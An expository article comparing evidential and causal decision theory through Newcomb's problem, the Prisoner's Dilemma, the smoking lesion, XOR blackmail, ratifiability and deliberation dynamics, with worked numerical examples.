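The threshold varies with the payoffs. In the textbook's version, the prisoners serve 1 year each if both stay silent and 5 each if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the partner serves 8. EDT then recommends silence if the probability that both prisoners make the same choice is above 2/3. At 80%, a prisoner expects to serve 2.4 years by staying silent and 4 by confessing.

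### Is the Prisoner's Dilemma a Newcomb problem?

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that these are the same problem. He rewrote the dilemma so that each of two prisoners may take $1,000 or leave it. A prisoner who leaves it gets nothing for doing so, but the partner gets $1 million. Each therefore has a sure thousand on offer, and perhaps also a million that nothing they do can affect. This matches Newcomb's problem except that the million depends on the partner instead of a prediction. Lewis removed that difference in steps:

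1. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice. It could come at the same time or later, as long as the chooser cannot influence it.
2. Nobody has to make a prediction. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose result could justify one.
3. Simulation is such a process. One could build a replica of the chooser, put it in the same predicament and see whether it takes its thousand.
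4. The replica can be a poor one. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. EDT and CDT disagree whenever the chooser's estimate of the replica's reliability, averaged over the two acts, is above (1 + r)/2. With these amounts, that is 0.5005.
5. The most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner.

A Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each player. In the running game, Rose's own cap, worth 1 to her, corresponds to the thousand she can keep for certain, and Bill's cap, worth 2 to her, corresponds to the million. The ratio r is therefore 1/2, and EDT starts to recommend cooperating at a match probability of (1 + r)/2, or 3/4. This threshold is much higher than in Newcomb's problem because Rose gives up half of what she hopes to get, instead of a thousandth.

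Lewis concluded that people who would leave the thousand when the predictor is reliable hold the same opinion as people who would cooperate when their partner is similar enough, and he rejected that opinion in both cases. He also thought the Prisoner's Dilemma shows that Newcomb's problem is not too fanciful to matter, because such dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that the comparison removes what makes the dilemma puzzling. To treat Bill as a predictor, Rose must be confident that he will do what she does. The more confident she is, the less seriously she can take the two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. If she rules them out, she is choosing between 2 and 1 and is no longer tempted to exploit Bill. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defended Lewis against this argument.

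The objection is strongest for perfect copies, but Lewis explicitly allowed for unreliable replicas. At a match probability of 0.8, Rose still gives a 20% chance to the outcomes that Bermúdez thinks she must ignore, and EDT and CDT already disagree. Bermúdez later argued instead that the problems differ because a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma faces someone who is also reasoning about her, whereas a chooser in Newcomb's problem faces a settled fact. That difference matters to how Rose should estimate p or q, but once she has a number, neither formula takes Bill's reasons into account. Lewis acknowledged a narrower limit on his claim, which is that many pairs of prisoners are too unlike each other to reach the threshold. In such cases, he said, every conception of rationality recommends defecting.

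### Dependency hypotheses

In 1981 Lewis proposed a general way of finding the causally independent states that CDT needs. A dependency hypothesis is a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. If K₁ to Kₙ are all the dependency hypotheses she considers possible, then:

EU(A) = Cr(K₁) × U(A in K₁) + … + Cr(Kₙ) × U(A in Kₙ)

The credences in this formula are not conditional on the act. When Rose plays the running game with Bill in another room, she considers two hypotheses: that he will cooperate whatever she does, and that he will defect whatever she does. Defecting is better than cooperating by 1 under each hypothesis.

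But Rose may not be sure that her choice can't affect Bill's. Suppose she has credence k that he would find out her choice in time and copy it, in which case cooperating would bring her 2 and defecting 1. By cooperating, she then gains 1 with probability k and loses 1 with probability 1 − k, so CDT recommends cooperating if k is above 1/2. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding hypothesis is that her choice somehow determines what is in Box 2. CDT then recommends taking only Box 2 if k is above 0.001, because the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss. Schmidtz and Wright reach a similar verdict: they would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the contents, but only the opaque one if they could not rule it out. Some people may therefore favor taking one box because they don't quite believe that their choice can't affect the contents.

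Lewis's version also avoids a difficulty with Gibbard and Harper's. If nobody tosses a particular coin, it may be neither true nor false that it would have landed heads. An agent's credences in "it would land heads" and "it would land tails" may then fail to add up to 1, in which case Gibbard and Harper's formula doesn't work. Brian Skyrms's similar solution separates the factors outside the agent's influence from those within it and uses ordinary conditional probabilities for the latter. Lewis thought that causal decision theorists differed "mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls writing a paper arguing that this was too ecumenical. The versions nevertheless give the same advice in Newcomb's problem and the running game.

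### Interventions on a causal diagram

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines both theories in the notation that statisticians use for cause and effect. A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and each variable has its own equation. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

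The theatre troupe example shows how this differs from conditioning. Learning that the leading lady is ill raises the leading man's chance of being ill from 17% to 43%, but if somebody made her ill every night by drugging her tea, his chance would stay at 17%.

Let A be the agent's act, U her utility and U(a) the utility she would have if an intervention set her act to a. E stands for an expected value, and m for the agent's own model of the situation, which may be mistaken. Sjölander's definitions are:

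EDT: choose the act a with the highest E(U | A = a; m)

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(U(a); m)

For Newcomb's problem, let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if she takes only Box 2, and let Y be 1 if the predictor expected her to take both and 0 otherwise. With x for the small sum and z for the large one:

U = xA + z(1 − Y)

In Sjölander's diagram, the prediction depends on the agent's decision theory and on other facts about her, such as age and education. These also affect her act, which is why the act and the prediction are correlated. There is no arrow from A to Y, since the prediction came first. An intervention that changes A from 0 to 1 therefore leaves Y as it was and adds x to her utility, so CDT takes both boxes. EDT takes only Box 2 if

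P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) > x/z

If the predictor has accuracy p for both acts, the left-hand side is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. With $1,000 and $1 million, the condition is 2p − 1 > 0.001, so p must again be above 0.5005. The equation also covers the running game if A = 1 means that Rose defects, Y = 1 means that Bill defects, x = 1 and z = 2. The condition is then 2p − 1 > 1/2, so p must be above 3/4.

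Sjölander's expectations are averages over a population of agents, whereas Rose's credences are about her own case. If an act helped most people and harmed a minority, his version of CDT would recommend it to everyone, including those it harmed. He calls the rule of maximizing one's own expected utility under an intervention "personal decision theory", and suspects that some earlier writers meant this by CDT. The two theories recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes adds x for every agent.

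### Correlation in the stag hunt

In the running game, CDT never cooperates, but it has no such objection to hunting stag. If p is again Rose's match probability and q her overall credence that Bill will hunt stag, the values are:

EDT: EU(stag) = 4p, EU(hare) = 3

CDT: EU(stag) = 4q, EU(hare) = 3

Under both theories, Rose should hunt stag if her credence that Bill will do so is above 3/4, but the theories use different credences. Suppose she is undecided, giving each of her own acts a probability of 1/2, and her match probability is 0.9. Then q is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. CDT uses q, so stag is worth 2 and she should hunt hare. EDT uses the match probability, so stag is worth 3.6 and she should hunt stag. If she instead knew that Bill nearly always hunts stag, she should join him under both theories.

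A negative correlation can reverse the disagreement. Suppose Rose and Bill grew up as rivals, and when one is bold the other tends to be cautious. Rose's credence that Bill will hunt stag might be 0.8 overall but only 0.7 given that she hunts stag herself. Hunting stag then has an expected value of 3.2 under CDT, which recommends it, and 2.8 under EDT, which recommends hunting hare.

If Bill is an exact copy of Rose, EDT compares only the outcomes in which their choices match, worth 4 and 3, and so reaches the payoff-dominant equilibrium without a theory of equilibrium selection. Under CDT, the resemblance helps only once Rose has some idea of what she will do. As she leans towards stag, her credence that Bill will hunt stag rises, and if that credence passes 3/4, CDT recommends stag too.

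## Which of the two theories gives better advice?

EDT and CDT can each be applied consistently, so the debate between them is about how well their followers do and whether either theory gives plainly bad advice in some case. Both theories face such cases.

### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

When the being is 90% accurate, one-boxers leave with $900,000 on average and two-boxers with $101,000. One-boxers argue that if two-boxing were rational, two-boxers would not end up poorer.

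Lewis answered in 1981 that the problem rewards irrationality. The being put the million in place for people it expected to choose badly. A two-boxer nearly always faces a choice between $1,000 and nothing, and takes the $1,000. A one-boxer nearly always faces a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and takes the smaller sum. Among the people whose Box 2 was full, the few two-boxers got $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Lewis granted that one-boxers were "richly pre-rewarded" (quoted in Price 2011, *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*), but thought this proved nothing. He didn't expect to convert them, and called the dispute a standoff.

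The two sides disagree about whom to compare. Lewis compares people who had the same opportunities, meaning the same contents in Box 2. One-boxers object that a chooser can't see which opportunity she has, and that her choice is good evidence about it. In 2019 Ian Wells tried to turn the argument against EDT. He described a problem in which, he claimed, followers of EDT predictably end up poorer than followers of CDT despite having equal opportunities. Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, replied that Wells had not found such a problem.

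A variant by the statistician Radford Neal shows how much the answer depends on the comparison. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes a predictor who fills everyone's Box 2 if most people in their population would take one box, and otherwise leaves every Box 2 empty. Rose knows that 80% of her population would choose the same way, but not which way. If she considers herself typical, her choice is 80% likely to match the majority's. Under EDT, taking only Box 2 then has an expected value of $800,000, and taking both has an expected value of $201,000.

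Yet in Rose's population, whichever kind it is, two-boxers end up exactly $1,000 richer than one-boxers. If we pool two populations of equal size, one of each kind, the one-boxers average $800,000 and the two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers belong to the population whose boxes are full. The money alone can't settle which theory gives better advice. Neal sides with the two-boxers because nobody can choose which population to belong to, while an evidentialist will reply that Rose doesn't know which one she belongs to.

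### The smoking lesion

The best-known objection to EDT uses a medical example. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Susan would enjoy smoking, but smoking is a sign that she has the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend that she abstain. Almost everyone thinks this is a mistake, because abstaining doesn't change whether she has the lesion.

In 1982 Ellery Eells developed what philosophers call the tickle defence of EDT. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, Susan can notice the desire, or "tickle", before she decides. Here is an invented population of 1,000 in which this is how it works:

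| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Crave cigarettes, have lesion | 360 | 90 |
| Crave cigarettes, no lesion | 40 | 10 |
| No craving, have lesion | 10 | 40 |
| No craving, no lesion | 90 | 360 |

Overall, 74% of smokers have the lesion and only 26% of abstainers do. But among people with a craving, the figure is 90% for smokers and abstainers alike. Once Susan notices her craving, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT permits her to smoke. The craving screens off her act from the lesion, as the food screened off one actor's illness from the other's.

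The defence fails if the lesion influences how people decide instead of what they want. Eells thought this could not happen among rational people, who would all use the correct decision rule. Neal answers that careful people have disagreed about the correct rule for decades. He imagines a case in which everybody wants to smoke and knows the statistics, and the lesion makes people more likely to follow CDT. No telltale craving precedes Susan's choice, so EDT recommends abstaining. Ahmed considers the case absurd because he thinks any realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation.

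Neal thinks Susan should smoke even then. He adds that if she followed EDT, she would pay a small sum to find out whether she has the lesion, although she would smoke whatever the result. Ahmed has answered a similar argument about Newcomb's problem. Before the test, her act is a symptom of something she doesn't know, and afterwards it isn't, so she faces two different problems and may treat them differently. The ordinary smoking lesion is therefore weak evidence against EDT, and people have less firm intuitions about the version in which the two theories do give different advice.

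### When the tickle defence applies to two players

The same reasoning can remove the correlation between Rose and Bill. Suppose their choices are linked only because they had the same generous upbringing. Rose notices that she feels generous and concludes that Bill probably does too. If her credence that he will cooperate is now 0.8 whatever she does, cooperating has an expected value of 1.6 and defecting 2.6, so EDT recommends defecting.

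Ahmed pointed out an exception, which arises when two players share a way of deliberating, as copies do, and not just a starting inclination. Rose then can't tell from her desires, or from how she is leaning halfway through, where her reasoning will end. She finds that out only by deciding, so her decision is still evidence about Bill's.

Knowing how other people behave can also remove the correlation. As Neal observes, if Rose already knows what fraction of people like her and Bill cooperate, and has no other information linking the two of them, her own choice doesn't change her credence about him. If she doesn't know the fraction, her choice is evidence about it. Suppose she initially considers every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. Cooperating then raises her credence that Bill will cooperate from 1/2 to 2/3, and defecting lowers it to 1/3. Her match probability is 2/3, which is below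 the 3/4 that EDT requires in the running game, so she should still defect.

With other payoffs, this weak link is more than enough for EDT to recommend helping the other player. In Neal's version, each player can take $1,000 or send the other $1 million. EDT recommends sending the million unless the player already has the equivalent of about a thousand observations, evenly split between the two choices. Neal himself would take the $1,000.

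He also gives an example with many players. A conscientious liberal knows that most conscientious people are conservative, and regards her decision to vote as evidence about whether other conscientious people will vote. EDT tells her to stay at home because voting would be evidence of higher conservative turnout, even though her vote would help her own side very slightly.

### XOR blackmail

David Lewis accused EDT of recommending an irrational policy of managing the news. XOR blackmail, which Sjölander lists among the problems that divide the theories, turns this into a charge with a price. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or": one or the other but not both.)

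Rose has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She gives the rumour a 1% chance of being true. An honest and extremely accurate predictor finds out whether it is true, and predicts whether Rose would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to ask for it. He writes only if she has termites or will pay, but not both. He explains all this in the letter.

Suppose the letter arrives and the predictor is infallible. If Rose pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because the termites are either there or not, and paying costs $1,000 in both cases.

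| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would pay** | letter, loses $1,000 | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| **Would refuse** | no letter, loses nothing | letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

People who would pay have termites just as often as people who would refuse, and they lose $990 more on average. Their only gain is that if they receive the letter, they don't have termites.

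An evidentialist can point out that among people who actually receive a letter, payers lose far less than refusers. This is the argument about wealth again, and again the answer depends on whom one compares. The tickle defence may also help. If Rose can tell what it is about her that the predictor relied on, she can work out from the letter whether she has termites before she decides, and paying adds no further news. Where she can't tell, the charge stands. (Functional decision theory also refuses to pay.)

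### Deterministic twins

The most direct case against CDT is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of a deterministic computer program. The copies receive identical inputs, and each cares only about its own payoff. Unless something malfunctions, they will make the same choice, so in the running game they will get either 2 each or 1 each.

CDT recommends defecting. If one copy is 99% confident that the other will defect, then under CDT the expected value is 0.02 for cooperating and 1.02 for defecting. But the copy knows that if it cooperates, it will get 2. Critics find it perverse to compare acts using values that the agent doesn't expect to get from either one.

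A causalist can reply that these numbers are estimates of what each act would bring about, given whatever the other copy is going to do, rather than forecasts. If the other copy is going to defect, cooperating would leave this copy 1 worse off. If the other is going to cooperate, this copy is already fortunate and could get 3 by defecting. The reply is consistent, but it relies on the two outcomes in which only one copy defects, which the copy knows to be impossible. Ahmed devised simpler cases that challenge this point without a second player.

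### Betting on the past

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment describes two of Ahmed's cases. In the first, Rose is certain of determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and either act is a bet on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the world and the laws together guarantee that she will keep her arm down.

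| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise arm** | $10 | −$1 |
| **Keep arm down** | $1 | −$10 |

Rose can't influence the past or the laws, and raising her arm is better by $9 in each column, so CDT recommends raising it. But if she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1, while if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed and Kment both think she should keep it down, as EDT recommends.

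In the second case, Rose is confident that a certain deterministic law holds. She can assert it or deny it, and wants only to say something true. On the usual account, if she had acted differently, the past would have been the same and a small violation of the laws would have produced the different act. So if she truly asserts the law, then had she denied it, the law would have been broken and her denial would have been true. CDT therefore rates denying the law at least as highly as asserting it, however good her evidence for it.

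James Joyce defended CDT's advice in a version of the first case where Rose is only highly confident of determinism. He argued that if the past and the laws settle what she does, she isn't really choosing, so she should deliberate on the assumption that they don't. On that assumption, raising her arm is the better bet. Kment doubts that determinism rules out real decisions, and offers a counterexample. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, someone nearly certain of determinism should bet against it to win the dollar.

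Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson instead proposed repairing the theory by having an agent ignore any outcome that she is sure could follow from her act only if a law were broken. In the first case, this rules out winning by raising the arm and losing by keeping it down, so Rose keeps it down. Kment responds by adding a coin, tossed yesterday, that had a 40% chance of heads. Raising her arm now wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Rose should expect to win 40% of the time by raising her arm and 60% of the time by keeping it down. But she could win or lose with either act without any law being broken, so the repair excludes no outcomes, and under the repaired theory she should still raise her arm.

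### Kment's compromise

Kment wants a theory that handles Ahmed's cases as EDT does without always one-boxing. His proposal is that an agent should hold fixed everything her decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws, and should assess each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all of that. He proves that this amounts to a weighted average:

U(A) = w × (EDT's value for A) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value for A)

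EDT's value here assumes that the unaffected facts settle whether she does A, and CDT's value assumes that they don't. The weight w is her credence that they do, given that A is compatible with them.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and Rose thinks it equally likely that the million is there or not. If she is certain that the past and the laws settle her choice, taking only Box 2 is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. If she is certain that they don't, the values are $500,000 and $501,000. Because the first gap is so much larger, a credence of about 0.2% in determinism is enough to favor one-boxing if Rose is undecided about what she will do. On this theory, two-boxing is mainly for people who are convinced that determinism is false. A program that knows it is deterministic should follow EDT, and so cooperate with its exact copy.

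The theory's advice has an awkward jump. If Rose believes that the past makes one of her acts 99.99% probable, without guaranteeing it, she should take both boxes. If she becomes certain that the past guarantees the act, she should take only one, and taking both goes from being worth $1,000 more than taking one to being worth $979,000 less. Kment replies that the jump follows from assessing each act only where it is possible. Under determinism, an act is possible only if Rose performs it, so assuming that it is possible gives her strong evidence about the prediction. This explains the jump, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks that a 0.01% chance of doing otherwise shouldn't matter so much.

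### How does the predictor do it?

Neal thinks the debate has gone on so long because philosophers don't specify the predictor's method. He considers two methods and argues that CDT gives the right answer for both.

A predictor could use existing technology to sort people into categories, based on facts such as education or brain volume, and then use data on how each category tends to choose. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% would take one box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% would. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It correctly predicts the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend one-boxing.

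However, EDT and CDT disagree only if participants don't know too much. A participant who knows her category and how the predictor treats it can calculate the chance that Box 2 is full, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. EDT then joins CDT in recommending both boxes, just as it lets Susan smoke once she has noticed her craving. Neal argues that the participant would take both boxes whatever she learned about the causes linking her to the prediction, and should therefore take both even without learning about them. Ahmed rejects this inference, so specifying the predictor's method makes two-boxing more intuitive but does not refute EDT.

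Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the person's thoughts in detail. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious, in which case Rose can't tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulated one. If she is real, taking only Box 2 costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, doing so causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With a credence of 1/2 in each, one-boxing is better by $499,500 even under CDT.

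The calculation works only if the simulated Rose cares what the real one gets. Neal thinks it would be bizarre if she didn't, but a simulated Rose who cared only about herself would have no reason to give up the $1,000. The argument therefore doesn't help CDT with the deterministic twins, who are selfish by stipulation. Neal also limits his conclusions to human choosers. He notes that a predictor could easily copy and run a program, and leaves open whether an AI should choose as a person should. Price had earlier made a similar distinction, recommending one-boxing with the most "supernatural" predictors and two-boxing with realistic ones, but he reached it by rethinking what causation is.

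### Scoring the theories

Sjölander complains that authors call one theory better than another without saying what "better" means. He takes the point of view of a policy-maker who could make everyone follow the same decision theory, for instance through education. By his measure, the best theory is the one that would produce the highest average utility.

He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT by this measure if the agents' models of their situation are correct and the theory they follow affects their utility only through their acts. The smoking lesion meets the second condition. Newcomb's problem may not, because a predictor might detect which theory a person follows. In that case, CDT scores higher only if the probability of a two-boxing prediction is less than 0.001 higher when everyone follows CDT than when everyone follows EDT. This threshold is the ratio of the small sum to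 the large one.

If the predictor looks only at age and schooling, teaching everyone EDT leaves the predictions unchanged, so Δ is 0 and CDT wins by $1,000. If the predictor can detect the change in how people think and Δ is 0.8, EDT wins by $799,000. Applied to XOR blackmail with an infallible predictor, the same measure favours CDT by $990, so neither theory wins every time. (Functional decision theory takes one box and refuses the blackmailer.)

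A causalist can accept all these scores. Teaching people to one-box before the predictor examines them would cause it to fill more boxes, which counts in favour of the teaching under CDT. But the policy-maker is deciding what to instil in advance, whereas Rose has to choose when the boxes are already in front of her. Critics of CDT also ask whether a bookmaker could exploit its followers for a sure profit.

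### What philosophers think

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31% towards taking one. In the 2009 survey the figures were 31% and 21%, and 47% gave some other answer. Among those who took a side, the share of two-boxers fell from about 60% to 56%, although the later survey covered a broader group of philosophers. Respondents chose between actions rather than theories, so the one-boxers include people who reject both EDT and CDT.

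## What happens when leaning toward an act changes what the agent expects of others?

In the stag hunt, leaning towards stag can make Rose more confident that Bill will hunt stag too, which gives her a further reason to hunt stag. But in other problems, the more an agent leans towards an act, the worse that act looks under CDT.

### Death in Damascus

The standard example is an old story that Gibbard and Harper adapted in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book that names one city, based on highly reliable predictions made weeks before. The man knows all this, including that he will die if he is in the named city and survive if he is in the other.

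Suppose survival is worth 1 to him and death 0, and the predictions are 90% accurate for either city. If he is sure he will stay in Damascus, his credence that the book lists Damascus is 0.9. Under CDT, staying is then worth 0.1 and going to Aleppo is worth 0.9. If he decides to go to Aleppo, these values are reversed, so CDT recommends whichever city he has not chosen.

EDT gives steadier advice. It assigns both cities a value of 0.1, because he will probably die whichever he chooses. If hiring a camel costs him anything, EDT therefore recommends staying.

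### Ratifiable acts

In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey added a test that the man's options fail. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is sure she will perform it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, made this precise. Let U(B | A) be the value that CDT would give to act B if the agent had just learned that she was going to do A. Then A is ratifiable if

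U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every available act B

Both sides of the comparison use the credences that go with A, and only the act changes. For the man in Damascus, U(stay | stay) is 0.1 and U(go | stay) is 0.9, so staying is not ratifiable. Going is not ratifiable either.

Jeffrey wanted the test to make EDT take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where that is the only ratifiable act. In the running game, only defecting is ratifiable. The stag hunt has the opposite difficulty from Damascus, because both acts are ratifiable. With a match probability of 0.9, if Rose is sure she will hunt stag, she values stag at 3.6 and hare at 3. If she is sure she will hunt hare, she values stag at only 0.4, so hare is better.

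Skyrms used a similar case, the "nice demon", to show that the ratifiability test does not reconcile EDT with CDT. A perfect predictor rewards the agent for doing what it predicted, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. If she starts out 90% confident that she will do the first act, CDT values it at 0.9 and the second at 0.2, so she leans further toward the first act and gets 1. Both acts are ratifiable, but EDT recommends the second, which yields 2. Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratifiability would not make EDT agree with CDT in every case.

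Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett have since proposed degrees of ratifiability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. With two acts, the degree for A is U(A | A) − U(B | A), and the agent should choose the act with the higher degree. If Bill is Rose's perfect copy, the degrees are 1 for stag (4 − 3) and 3 for hare (3 − 0), so the proposal favours hare. Harsanyi and Selten compared these same losses from deviating. Favouring hare is awkward here because two copies can only end up with 4 each from stag or 3 each from hare.

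### Deliberation in steps

The man in Damascus could shift his credence about what he will do a little at a time, revaluing the cities as he goes, instead of jumping from one certainty to the other. *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (Skyrms 1990) builds a theory of deliberation on this idea.

One of his rules works as follows. The value of the status quo is the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by the agent's current credences that she will perform them. An act's covetability, Cov, is the amount by which its own expected utility exceeds that average, or 0 if it does not. With P for the agent's credence that she will perform an act:

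new P(A) = (k × P(A) + Cov(A)) / (k + the sum of all covetabilities)

A higher k makes her move more slowly. *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), an online simulator by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, runs this rule on Death in Damascus and other problems.

Let k be 1, and suppose the man starts with a credence of 0.2 that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book says Aleppo is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so going is worth 0.74 and staying 0.26. The status quo is worth 0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.356, so Aleppo's covetability is 0.74 − 0.356 = 0.384. His new credence that he will go is (0.2 + 0.384) / 1.384, or about 0.42.

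| Step | Credence that he will go | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The values meet when his credence reaches 0.5, where he has no reason to lean further either way. If k is only 0.1, however, he overshoots. His credence goes from 0.20 to 0.83, then to 0.15 and 0.85, and keeps swinging. The path depends on the rule he follows. Skyrms said that a rule "seeks the good" if it raises the credence of an act only when the act beats the status quo, and raises the total credence of all the acts that do. All such rules still have the same resting points, as Pacuit notes in the lecture slides *Models of Strategic Reasoning*.

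In the stag hunt, Rose's final choice depends on her initial credence that she will hunt stag. With a match probability of 0.9, stag becomes the better act under CDT once that credence passes 0.8125. She ends up hunting stag if she starts above this threshold and hare if she starts below it. In the running game, she ends up defecting wherever she starts.

### An uneven case

The resting point is not always one half. Andy Egan devised a case in 2007, and Arntzenius (2008) added numbers to it in *No Regrets*. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, while not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but he puts the chance at 90% given that he presses and at 0% given that he doesn't.

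At first CDT values pressing at 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. Once he is sure he will press, the value drops to −89. He comes to rest when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, which makes pressing worth exactly 0. His credence that he will press is then 10/99, or about 10%. (The paper prints slightly different figures, through a slip in the arithmetic.)

Egan thought that pressing was plainly irrational and that CDT was therefore false. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, replied to a similar case of Egan's that this intuition comes from stopping after one step of deliberation. The same reply applies to Johnny. Once he is sure he won't press, he has good evidence that he is not a psychopath, and pressing looks attractive again. There is no obvious reason to stop deliberating at the step where refraining happens to look better. This explains why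 CDT changes its advice, though someone who shares Egan's intuition will still want a theory that tells Johnny not to press.

### What to do at the resting point

Philosophers disagree about what reaching the resting point achieves. Joyce argued in 2012 that an agent must use all the free information she can get before she acts, including what she learns from her own leanings. This takes her to the resting point, where the remaining acts tie and she may pick any of them. Arntzenius instead treated the final credences as the decision. On his view, decision theory determines how confident the man should be that he will go to Aleppo, but not whether going is rational. He admitted that this was "odd, to say the least", but he wanted a theory under which rational people don't regret a decision the moment they have made it. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's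 proposal relies on a mistaken calculation of expected utility in many of these cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's.

Armendt thinks CDT needs no addition. It evaluates acts by the agent's credences at each moment, and if thinking takes time or effort, she may reasonably act before she reaches a resting point. In a case like Death in Damascus, he advises the agent to notice where her deliberation is going and just pick. Some problems have no stable resting point. Schwarz is generally happy with CDT, but in his blog post *Decision problems without equilibria* he says he is not sure what to make of these problems.

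Reaching a credence of 0.5 doesn't make the man any safer. Under CDT each city is now worth 0.5 to him, but he must still put his chance of survival at 10%, because he believes that the book is 90% accurate. If he tossed a coin instead, and the predictions could not anticipate how it would land, he would survive half the time. Tossing the coin is also ratifiable, since knowing that he will toss it gives him no reason to prefer either city. But Paul Weirich pointed out in 1985 that the story could rule this out, for example by having Death hunt down anyone who randomizes.

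### The resting point as an equilibrium

The man and Death are in effect playing Matching Pennies, a game in which two people each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. If either player settles on heads or tails, the other has a reason to exploit that choice. The only Nash equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each player shows heads with probability one half and tails with probability one half. The man's deliberation also comes to rest at a probability of one half for each of his options.

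The correspondence is looser when the payoffs are uneven. Suppose the journey to Aleppo lowers the man's payoff by 0.1. His credence that Death will be in Aleppo then settles at 0.45, where going (1 − 0.45 − 0.1) and staying are both worth 0.45. If Death were a player who only wanted to catch the man, Death would also go to Aleppo with probability 0.45 in equilibrium. But in that equilibrium the man goes half the time, which makes Death indifferent between the two cities. When Death is a predictor, the man's credence that he will go settles at about 0.44 instead, because Death's predictions only have to be accurate and Death doesn't have to be indifferent.

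The match becomes exact if both players deliberate. Skyrms showed that when two players adjust their credences by rules that seek the good, and those rules and their starting credences are common knowledge, the points where both come to rest are the Nash equilibria of their game.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

The gap between the value CDT assigns to an act and what the agent expects to get from it can cost her money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. Rose may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 into each box that, according to the prediction, she would not buy. Rose and the seller both believe the prediction is 75% likely to be right.

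Let p₁ and p₂ be Rose's credences that the seller predicted she would buy box 1 and box 2, respectively, and p₀ her credence that he predicted she would buy neither. Box 1 contains money unless he predicted that she would buy it, and the same goes for box 2, so the probability of money is p₀ + p₂ for box 1 and p₀ + p₁ for box 2. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Under CDT, at least one box is therefore worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, so Rose should buy the box with the higher value. But whichever box she buys will contain money only 25% of the time, so she loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). Under EDT, each box is worth −$0.25, so she buys neither.

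Oesterheld and Conitzer then make the loss certain. On Monday, the day after the prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if Rose pays him $0.20. She knows that on Tuesday she will follow CDT, buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so under CDT she should pay on Monday. Yet she could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss.

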